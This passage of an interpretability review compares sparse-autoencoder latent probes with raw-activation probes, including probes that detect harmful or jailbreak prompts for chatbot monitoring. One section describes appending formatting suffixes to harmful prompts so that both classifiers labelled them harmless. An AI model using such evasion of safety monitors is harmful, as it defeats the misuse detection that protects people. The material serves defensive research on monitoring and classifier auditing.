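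The team chose k and the SAEs for the later experiments partly from test scores in the standard condition. They acknowledge this leak, which should favour SAEs if it has any effect. Adding SAE probes to the quiver could also work against them, because each extra method is another chance to overfit the validation data. The team therefore also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline in the standard condition, and the SAE probes still did worse.

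### Results in five conditions

In the standard condition, the quiver selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. Adding SAEs could not change the score on the other 99 datasets, so the whole drop came from these 14, where the SAE probes scored higher on validation but, on balance, lower on the test set. Similarly, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that raw-activation probes outperformed SAE features at recognising whether a question can be answered.

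SAE probes gave no consistent gain when training data was scarce, either. The quiver often selected them when the training set was very small, but only because many methods had perfect validation scores and the team broke ties in favour of SAEs. The selection rate is therefore weak evidence of their quality in this condition. When one class was much rarer than the other, the quiver also selected SAE probes more often, again without a consistent improvement in the test score. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes had the highest test score in many combinations of dataset and noise level, but they performed poorly as the noise increased, and adding them to the quiver brought no reliable benefit.

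An early version of the project, published online as *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, reported success with scarce data and with wrong labels. The lead authors, Subhash and Josh, later added a note that the results had become "substantially more negative". The results changed mainly because the baselines had improved.

The Llama replication used a single SAE and covered the standard condition, scarce data, class imbalance and label noise. SAE probes gave no overall improvement, though on a few datasets their advantage was larger than on any dataset with Gemma. Across eight SAE designs on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, probes on newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

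The SAE probes had no advantage under covariate shift, which the team tested on eight datasets whose test texts had been systematically changed. The living-room dataset shows one reason. A single latent separated the original English texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test texts into French. They then had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. The latent's description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", is accurate for English text but doesn't mention that the latent's activity depends on the language.

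### Pruning latents by their descriptions

The experiments so far test whether latents supply better directions, because no one used the latents' descriptions to build the probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also ran an experiment that used the descriptions. They reasoned that some latents in a sparse probe might work on the training texts by coincidence, and that a reader of the descriptions could identify and remove them. OpenAI's o1 model ranked the latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, without seeing how they performed on the shifted texts. The team then kept only the higher-ranked latents in the probe.

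Pruning improved performance on shifted texts for two of the three datasets tested, the living-room task and one about whether a sentence answers a question, but not for the third. The improvements were small compared with the loss caused by the shift.

The eight latents for the living-room task show how far the descriptions helped.

| o1's rank | Description, shortened | AUC on English texts | AUC on French texts |
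|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 4 | Locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 5 | Attractions and travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 7 | Technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Scientific experiments and laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

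Pruning is meant to remove latents like the one about technical terms, which scored 0.92 in English, the second-highest value, but below chance in French. Someone going by labels alone would have kept it, and o1 ranked it seventh. But the latent about laboratory equipment, which o1 ranked last, had the highest French score. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that either the descriptions need improvement or this latent picks up an accidental property of the test set.

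They describe o1's ranking as roughly matching performance in French, but the strength of the match depends heavily on one latent. The rank correlation across all eight latents is only 0.17, compared with 0.21 when they are ranked by their English scores, without descriptions. Excluding the laboratory latent raises the correlations to 0.75 for the descriptions and 0.43 for the English scores. Eight latents from one task are too few to show which ranking method is better. A larger version of the experiment would need this comparison throughout, because a probe with fewer inputs might generalise better even if those inputs were chosen without using descriptions.

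The team also looked at which single latent did best on each dataset, and found that its description didn't always match the concept. For basketball players, the best latent's description mentioned basketball teams and players. For places in Italy, the description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", although the latent responded to Italian concepts and had an AUC of 0.989. A latent described in terms of mathematical or programming notation scored about 0.99 on three different news topics, apparently by responding to the length of the text. A team that picked latents by description, as in the fraud example, would have missed a good classifier for Italian places but also avoided a bad one for news topics.

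### Pooling over tokens

An Anthropic team had earlier reported that, on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons, SAE classifiers slightly outperformed classifiers trained on raw activations. The team pooled over tokens, taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, and did the same for each coordinate of the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token.

Taking the maximum over tokens suits latents much better than raw activations, so applying it to both inputs favors the latents. A latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether the pattern it responds to appeared anywhere in the text. The maximum of a single raw activation coordinate usually has no such meaning, because a concept lies along a mixture of many coordinates. The maxima of different coordinates can also come from different tokens, which produces a vector unlike any activation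 the model had.

A better baseline learns where to look. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention-pooled probe with two learned vectors, q and v:

score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q).

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The weights aₜ are positive and sum to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the dot products of v and xₜ. Training adjusts q to give more weight to informative tokens. For example, in a long message with one suspicious link, the probe can put nearly all its weight on the link. Both q and v act on raw activations, so the method needs no SAE.

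On a random sample of 60 datasets with k = 128, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, which on its own would look like a real advantage for SAEs. The rate fell to 8.7% after the team added attention-pooled baselines and used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both the SAE probes and the baselines. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of wins out of 60. They would match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the exact rates probably depend on a few datasets. The fall is still large, and it came from improving the baseline alone.

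Pooling also affects a positive result by Gallifant and colleagues, who reported that SAE classifiers beat hidden-state probes on safety-related datasets. Their SAE classifiers pooled over tokens, while their baselines read one token. They also reduced each latent to on or off and gave the classifier the whole dictionary instead of k latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found that using on-off latents in their pooled setup made the probes worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that pooling can't fully explain the disagreement, because both groups pooled their latents. Finding the cause would also require matching the model, data, selection of latents and classifier.

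### Finding faults in datasets

An SAE latent helped reveal a flaw in one dataset, but an ordinary logistic regression probe pointed to the same flaw. The dataset contained texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A single latent told them apart with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The team checked the last token of each text and found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Any probe reading the last token could use this difference without learning anything about AI writing. When the team ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, the probe was also most active on punctuation.

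The latent's automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", did not help the team find the fault. They found it by looking at the texts on which the latent was active, a method that works equally well for any direction.

The other case was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent was active on ungrammatical text, but its activations often conflicted with the labels. Many of the disputed sentences did look wrong, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco". The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority verdict. By that standard, 25% of CoLA's labels were wrong. The figure may be too high, since CoLA's creators had found that native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. Of the five sentences labelled grammatical on which the latent was most active, two use a literary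 inversion that English allows, as in "seduce Ishtar he did", and the language models had also judged these ungrammatical.

A logistic regression probe found similar errors, so the SAE was not needed to find them. But the latents still seemed to have an advantage on sentences whose labels the judges had overturned. The team trained several classifiers on the original labels and tested them on the revised ones. Overall, they were about equally accurate. On the sentences with overturned labels, the single latent did best, followed by a probe on 128 latents, and the raw-activation baseline was well behind.

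This is weaker evidence than it appears. On the sentences whose labels were overturned, a classifier that had perfectly learned CoLA's labels would score 0% and a coin toss would score 50%, so any disagreement with the labels raises the score, whatever its cause. Since overall accuracy was about equal, a classifier that does better on these sentences must do worse on the rest. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a 12-point lead on those sentences requires a 4-point deficit on the other three quarters.

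A better argument for SAEs is that Kantamneni and colleagues found both faults by studying latents. They showed only afterwards, when they knew what to look for, that a baseline could have led them to the same conclusions. They also point out that there are already public tools for browsing latents, and that an SAE offers many separate features to inspect while a linear probe gives only one direction. These are reasons to expect SAEs to save researchers time, but the team did not measure this.

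### When one direction holds most of the variance

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) later tested substitutes that the 113-dataset study lacked, including random latents. They were studying massive activations, the enormous values that a few coordinates of a language model's activation take at a few tokens, often including the first in a text. These values stretch the data so much along one direction that the first principal component (PC1) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they examined.

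Such a direction can make an SAE look much better than it is. Let w be PC1's share of the variance. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost exactly, so nearly all their error lay in the remaining 1 − w, and

unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share outside PC1.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 held a share w = 0.99888 of the variance, and the SAEs left 33% of the rest unexplained. That is 0.00112 × 0.33 = 0.00037 of the total, so one could claim that the same SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance.

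Delisle and Tan tested how much of this variance matters for classification by training probes on four tasks: two on review sentiment, one on news topics and one on emotions. Every probe's input was averaged over the first 64 tokens. They trained their own SAEs for the sparse probes and chose latents by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a latent is active reveals about the label. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for five of their eight models.

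| Model | Full activation | PC1 removed | PC1 alone | 20 selected latents | 100 selected latents | 20 random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 38.2 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 | 86.4 | 38.4 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2 | 86.3 | 38.7 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.0 | 86.0 | 39.7 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 48.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.4 | 86.6 | 39.8 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 47.1 |

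Random guessing would average about 35%, since two of the tasks have two classes, one has four and one has six. The first principal component (PC1) alone is barely better than that, and removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points in every model. PC1 has most of the variance but carries almost none of the information these tasks need, so an experimenter who replaced a latent with it would be using a very weak substitute.

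For Gemma-2-9B, the scores in the table give retained shares of 1.15 for the full activation, 0.26 for 20 random latents and 0.10 for PC1, measured against the 20 selected latents with random guessing as the no-tool score. The raw activation does better than the latents it replaces, while random latents do far worse. In every model, even one selected latent beat 20 random ones. The selected latents did better than the random ones because the experimenters used labels to choose them.

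The choice of tokens had a large effect here too. On Gemma-2-9B, a probe on 20 latents reached 79.8% when it averaged over tokens and 69.1% when it used only the last one. Across the eight models, the difference was 8 to 18 points, larger than the gap between 20 latents and the full activation in any of them. A comparison that averaged over tokens for one method but not the other could easily reverse the ranking.

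PC1 doesn't explain why sparse probes on 20 SAE latents do worse than probes on raw activations. Massive activations could put SAEs at a disadvantage, since capacity used for PC1 isn't available for anything else, so Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations with PC1 removed. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error outside PC1 by a third. But with 20 latents, average probe accuracy changed by less than one point in every model.

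The SAE failed to beat raw activations, but an SAE can offer a classifier nothing that the raw activations lack and still describe them much more compactly than PCA does. Delisle and Tan compared how well SAEs and PCA reconstruct the variance outside PC1, giving each method 64 coefficients per token. On Gemma-2-9B, the next 64 principal components left 52% of that variance unexplained. A more flexible version of PCA, which picks the 64 largest components separately for each token, left 44%. The SAE left 21%, even though it also had to reconstruct PC1 from its 64 latents. SAEs beat both versions of PCA in all nine models they compared. Part of the SAE's advantage comes from having four times as many directions to choose from, and matching the number of coefficients doesn't correct for this.

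### Random controls that inherit the same problem

The dominance of PC1 also changes what a random substitute measures. A random direction overlaps only slightly with PC1, but if PC1 has 97% of the variance, as in GPT-2, it still accounts for most of the variation along almost any random direction. Delisle and Tan used single directions to predict how uncertain GPT-2 was about its next token. PC1 explained 5.7% of the differences in uncertainty. The 95th percentile of 32 random directions was 6.2%, but it dropped to 1.3% when they made the directions orthogonal to PC1. The unrestricted directions did as well as PC1 because they were largely noisy copies of it.

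Rules for selecting latents can fail for the same reason. A common rule ranks latents by how much worse the model's predictions get when each one is removed. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents by this measure had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Most of these top latents overlapped moderately with PC1 and reconstructed it jointly. Their components in other directions cancelled, but no longer did so when one of the latents was removed.

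Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents, chosen from a pool of fifty for their effect on the verb. On Pythia-1.4B, a small open research model, edits succeeded 0% of the time, whether the pool held the most important latents or random ones. After they excluded latents that overlapped with PC1 and refilled the pool from the same SAE, success rose to 32%. On Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, edits from the original pool succeeded 65% of the time and edits from random pools never did. Someone who ran only the Pythia comparison with the original pool would have concluded that the SAE's latents were no better than random ones, but the failure came from how the latents were chosen.

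### What could still favour latents

A reader's comment on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* objects to using one layer for every task. A model may represent a concept with a few latents at one layer and spread it over many at another. Where the concept is spread out, a raw-activation probe can still combine many weak signals, while a sparse probe is limited to k latents. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the layer where the baselines did best, so the objection has some merit. Adding probes from several layers to both sides of the comparison would address it.

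They also concede that someone might build a better SAE probe, but say the baselines would deserve equal effort. For Delisle and Tan's sparse probes, going from 20 latents to 100 narrowed the gap to the full activation from 5–7 points to 1–4. Their SAEs were small and trained on only 5 million tokens, so larger ones might narrow it further. But each added latent makes the classifier harder to read, which weakens the reason for using an SAE.

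Even a dictionary containing exactly the variables a model uses might give a classifier little advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing it in small models trained on board games, where researchers know the true features. With enough labels, logistic regression may find much the same directions without the dictionary. The results on 113 datasets are therefore strong evidence against choosing SAEs for ordinary classification, but much weaker evidence against the idea that latents correspond to something real in the model. They also don't establish that the two kinds of probe are equivalent, since that would require fixing a margin for equivalence in advance.

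Someone might want a classifier with only twenty latents as inputs so that they can inspect each one. On the tasks in the table, its accuracy would be about 5 to 7 points lower than that of a raw-activation probe. Whether latents are the best twenty inputs is still open, because the random latents were chosen without labels and the raw-activation probe used every coordinate. Answering this would require comparisons with twenty neurons and twenty principal components, selected with the same labels and by the same rule as the latents.

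## Detecting harmful requests: latents against linear probes

Companies that run chatbots need to catch requests for help with weapons or crime, including requests whose wording hides what the user wants. In 2024, Anthropic reported signs that classifiers built on SAE latents might work better than those built on raw activations. A few months later, Google DeepMind found in its own comparison that raw activations did better, and it gave SAE research lower priority partly as a result.

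### Anthropic's classifiers for bioweapons prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained logistic regressions to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one set called "human". The classifiers took either latents or raw activations from the model's middle layer as input, using the values at the last token or the maximum over all tokens. The latent classifiers could use every latent in the dictionary, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero.

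How latents compared with raw activations depended on the test set. When the classifiers used maximum values over tokens, latents matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic sets, both in a small 18-layer model and in Claude 3 Sonnet. On the human set, using the last token worked better than using maxima in the small model, and raw activations slightly beat latents in Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues suspected that pooling had encouraged overfitting, since it gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt. They called raw activations a strong baseline and asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

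The latent classifier had its clearest lead on a synthetic dataset that the team had translated into other languages and into encodings such as base64. Its AUC was 0.96, against 0.90 for the classifier trained on raw activations. But the latents came from a dictionary trained on a mix that was 90% biology data, and the raw-activation classifier had no equivalent advantage. Testing principal components fitted to the same biology data would have helped show how much of the lead came from the extra data.

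### DeepMind's test on new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of detecting harmful intent in prompts, a task they chose because they expected SAEs to do well on it. They thought a probe on a few latents for concepts like danger or violence would be less likely than a probe on raw activations to pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless training prompts, so it would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

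They trained the probes on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, using wordings meant to make a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. They also put harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text. They labeled a prompt harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

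The out-of-distribution test changed all of these elements. Its prompts came from different sources, including a benchmark of requests that only look harmful. It used two jailbreaks that were absent from the training data, and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts. All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

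The raw-activation probe had an AUC of 1.0 on training and validation prompts and 0.999 out of distribution. Single latents were much worse and couldn't fit even the training prompts. Sparse probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap, and those with about twenty could fit the training set. The probes that fit the training set were nearly perfect on new prompts from the same distribution but noticeably worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Choosing latents by mean difference or with a sparsity penalty gave similar results, so the selection method probably doesn't explain the weaker performance.

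Pooling mattered much less than in Anthropic's study. Taking maxima over tokens was only slightly better than reading the marker that ends the user's message. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model already gathers the relevant information at that marker.

They also worried that their SAEs were unsuited to the task because Google had trained them on general text rather than on chats with the model. They retrained some from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others on it. Both helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the raw-activation probe. Adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference, although the experiments were noisy.

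The raw-activation probe scored 0.999 on this shift, so an SAE probe could at best have matched it. The latents transferred worse, but the experiment doesn't test whether they would help on a shift where raw-activation probes fail.

### Probing latents and probing the reconstruction

A sparse probe can fail because it has too few latents or because the SAE has lost something the task needs. To check for losses, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂. Substituting the decoder's formula for x̂ gives

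w·x̂ + a = Σⱼ (w·dⱼ)zⱼ + (w·b + a).

A probe on the reconstruction is thus a linear classifier on all the latents, whose weight on latent j must equal w·dⱼ. It isn't restricted to k latents, so a shortage of latents can't explain a poor score. The table gives the raw-activation probe's AUC and the drop in AUC when the probe used a reconstruction instead.

| Probe input | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | Out of distribution |
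|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation (AUC) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Original SAE's reconstruction (loss) | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Chat-trained SAE's reconstruction (loss) | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If the losses are also measured in AUC, the original SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.95 out of distribution. The probe would then rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one in twenty pairs, compared with about one in a thousand for the raw activation.

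Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAE discards information relevant to harmful intent, but its reconstructions of familiar prompts kept enough information for a probe to classify them almost perfectly. Perhaps the SAE kept several cues that separate HarmBench from Alpaca but lost part of the signal that also works on new jailbreaks, or perhaps it reconstructs unusual prompts badly. If a second probe trained on reconstructions of the out-of-distribution prompts scored well on held-out prompts of that kind, the reconstructions must still contain the information, and the original probe would have learned the wrong cues.

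Further training on chat data roughly halved the gap between the SAE probes and the raw-activation probe, but it reduced the reconstruction's out-of-distribution loss by only about a fifth. The training may therefore have helped mainly by concentrating the concept in fewer latents.

A probe's poor score on the reconstruction also doesn't prove that the latents lack the information. Suppose two latents have the same decoder direction, but one is active on harmful prompts and the other on harmless ones. The reconstruction adds their contributions together, so a probe on it can't tell them apart, but a classifier with a separate weight for each latent can. Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers of this kind.

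Bricken and colleagues also tested the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, x − x̂. Where latents did worse than raw activations, adding the predictions of a classifier trained on this residual closed the gap. Surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as the latents or the raw activations. They suggest that the penalty on activity makes latents activate too weakly. If a latent should contribute 10 along its direction but contributes only 9, the residual contains the missing 1, and a classifier can scale it up. A concept can therefore be easy to read from the residual even when the dictionary has a latent for it.

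### Why the sparse probes transferred badly

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of latents for it. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them imprecisely. It may also represent accidental cues just as well as real ones, so that restricting the probe to a few latents would not favor the real ones. They guessed that a combination of these was responsible, and said they were no longer sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution.

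A reader commenting on the study also suggests that the model may have its own concept of harmful intent, close to the benchmark's definition but not identical to it. A latent for that concept would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, yet it might reveal more about the model. The reader proposes predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. This would more directly test whether latents reflect variables the model uses.

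The DeepMind team described the probing results as disheartening but not enough to change direction on their own. They also cited negative results from other groups on probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). They argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat good baselines. The team stopped prioritising fundamental SAE research for the time being, but kept SAEs as a tool and still expected them to help investigate puzzling model behaviour.

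### Tests on other classifiers

Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI got a result more favourable to latents with a version of ChatGPT-4o, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used an SAE with about half a million latents and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for moderation categories such as harassment and violence. Probes on maxima of latents beat probes on the raw activation at the last token. However, the latent probes generalised worse in two of four tests of transfer from English to other languages or from single messages to conversations.

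Taking maxima of raw activations made those probes worse. Tillman and Mossing didn't compare against attention-pooled probes, which had removed much of the pooled latents' lead in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Tillman and Mossing also tried taking the maxima before the step that sets most latents to zero, and the classifier did about as well, which suggests that sparsity wasn't responsible for the gain. Before that step, each latent's value is eⱼ·x + cⱼ, a linear function of the activation. The benefit may therefore come from taking maxima along useful directions, however one finds them.

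Labelled examples can supply such directions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a probe called MultiMax with the formula

score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ·yₜ),

where yₜ is the activation at token t after a small neural network has transformed it, and training on labels sets each vₕ. They developed it to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in long prompts, where a few harmful tokens can get lost in an average. The work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Its classifiers are probes on activations and prompted language models, with no SAE among them, so it isn't a test of latents. But MultiMax would be a suitable substitute for pooled latents in a rerun of OpenAI's comparison.

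Tillman and Mossing had more success with a method that needs no SAE. They appended a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and probed the last token. This worked better than pooled latents when labeled data was scarce and about as well when it was plentiful. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of such a question matters, using three open models and attack datasets that the probes hadn't seen in training. Asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on a Llama model and 3.2 on a Gemma model. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B raised it by 3.6 and 2.7, so the retained shares were 0.95 and 0.84. On both models the two versions passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points. The third model, from the Qwen family, gained little from either version. The meaningful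 labels did better than A and B when the probe could wrongly flag only 1% of harmless prompts, which is closer to how a company would use it.

David and Fomin work at Zenity, a security vendor. An earlier Zenity study, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), compared latents directly with raw activations. Fomin assembled 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, trained on all but one, and tested on the one left out. With Llama-3.1-8B, the raw-activation classifier reached an AUC of 0.912 and the SAE classifier 0.838. With 0.5 as the score for no tool, the retained share is 1.22. The raw activations came from layer 31 and the latents from layer 27, but the difference in layers probably didn't help the raw activations much, because their overall accuracy was slightly higher at layer 27 than at layer 31.

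The main exception comes from a different task. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes classifiers that find names, addresses and other personal data in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese company. For privacy reasons, the training data were synthetic. On real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal data than raw-activation probes or attention probes did, and Rakuten deployed them. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes when predictions had to cover exactly the right tokens to count as correct, and beat them when partial overlap was enough.

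These probes classified each token separately, so the advantage can't come from pooling a whole prompt into one vector. Goodfire suggests several other reasons, including a larger shift between training and use, a smaller dictionary relative to the activation, and Japanese text, which the underlying Llama model doesn't officially support. On English-only data, the SAE probes had no advantage. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result, says the latents its probe used were very interpretable but doesn't report the evidence. Rerunning the pipeline with a frozen SAE would show whether the gain depends on what the latents learned.

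### Reading latents to audit a classifier

An auditor might accept lower accuracy in exchange for seeing what a classifier relies on. In the best example, from Bricken and colleagues, a latent with a strong weight towards "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings. Most prompts with such instructions in the synthetic training data happened to be harmless.

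The team wrote three suffixes that activated this latent and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both the latent classifier and the raw-activation classifier then labeled almost all of the resulting 900 prompts harmless, so the latent had helped the team find a weakness in a classifier that didn't use latents.

They also ran, in effect, a replacement ablation on the audit. They found the raw activation coordinates with the largest weights, read the texts that activated them most, and wrote suffixes based on those texts, mostly variations on "thank you for your help". Most harmful prompts with these suffixes were still classified as harmful. But single coordinates are a weaker substitute than the raw-activation probe's whole weight vector would be, which Kantamneni and colleagues had used to find similar faults.

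SAE latents also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison, so the SAE may have contributed to the raw-activation probe's near-perfect score. They weren't sure they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, but thought simpler methods could plausibly have found it with more time.

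Fomin made the audit systematic by measuring how far each latent's weight wⱼ depends on any one dataset:

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ,

where wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight after retraining without dataset i. If a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.1 when a collection of company emails is left out, r is 0.125, and the latent probably helps by recognising the emails. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important latents were shortcuts of this kind. The measure may overcount, since it takes the worst of many retrainings and closely related latents can trade weight without any change in what the classifier does.

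Fomin also found that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy from latents and 89% from raw activations. This fits DeepMind's suspicion that latents are good at representing accidental cues. Yet David and Fomin note that the earlier study did not find that these shortcuts caused the poor performance on new datasets. An auditor could therefore have an accurate list of suspicious latents and still not know why the classifier fails. In the comments on DeepMind's post, the researcher Sam Marks doubted that interpretability helps most with finding such cues. He argued that its real advantage is in removing a known cue without needing labelled data that isolates it.

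## Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Marks's argument draws on an experiment he had published a year earlier. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in that training set, so the classifier can fit the labels by learning either one. Marks and colleagues then inspected the latents the classifier relied on and deleted those unrelated to profession, a method they call SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming).

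### How SHIFT works

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public dataset that records each person's profession and gender. The first version of the experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and a later version added Gemma-2-2B. Both versions used a linear probe on the model's activations as the classifier.

SHIFT starts by finding the latents that affect the classifier's answers. Let m be the classifier's loss on one biography, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The effect of latent j is the change in m when zⱼ becomes zero. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for each latent, and the Pythia experiment used 16 SAEs with more than half a million latents between them. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects from gradients:

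effect of latent j ≈ −zⱼ · ∂m/∂zⱼ

The estimate is exact only if m changes linearly as zⱼ falls to zero. For Pythia, they allowed for curvature by combining the gradients at ten evenly spaced points between the latent's actual value and zero. They summed each latent's effects over all tokens, averaged the sums over biographies, and kept the latents with the largest effects. This left 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

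They then looked at the texts that activate each latent most and the tokens whose probabilities it changes most. They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia latents irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents. They set the latents they judged irrelevant to zero and, in an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same male professors and female nurses with those latents still at zero.

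The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives accuracy in percent. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the one predicted from gender alone, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
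|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Random latents | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Latents chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
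| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data with correct profession labels. Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier whose only inputs are the activation's similarities to each of several concept vectors.

Male professors and female nurses fit the pattern in the training data, so profession and gender predict the same answer for them. For female professors and male nurses, the two predict opposite answers, so any answer matches exactly one of them. We can therefore work out the accuracy on each half of the test set from the profession and gender columns. The original Pythia classifier was right about profession for 99.3% of the people who fit the pattern and 24.5% of those who didn't. SHIFT changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining brought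 them to 95.1% and 91.1%.

On Gemma, the deletions alone raised accuracy on the people who broke the pattern from 35.8% to 74.5%, but lowered it on the others from 99.6% to 77.5%. Retraining the classifier raised both accuracies above 92%, so the model still contained the information about profession. The deletions had mainly disrupted the old classifier's use of it.

### What the random comparison replaced

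The random comparison used the same SAEs, classifier and number of deletions, but chose the latents to delete at random. No score changed by more than 0.4 points, so the comparison's retained share is about zero. This rules out that deleting any 55 latents would help, but few people would have expected it to.

The random latents almost certainly came from the full dictionaries. If they had come from the list of 67, at least 43 of the 55 would have been among those that Marks and colleagues deleted, and the scores could hardly have stayed the same. A random draw from half a million latents has less than a 1% chance of including any of the 67, so the comparison is close to deleting nothing.

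Deleting 55 of the 67 latents at random would be a better test of whether reading the latents mattered. On average, this would leave ten irrelevant latents and two relevant ones, whereas SHIFT leaves twelve relevant ones, so random deletion might well do much worse. Deleting the whole list would also be a useful control, especially on Gemma, where SHIFT kept only three latents. If a classifier retrained after deleting all 46 also reached 95%, reading them would have added very little. The paper's comparisons include neither control.

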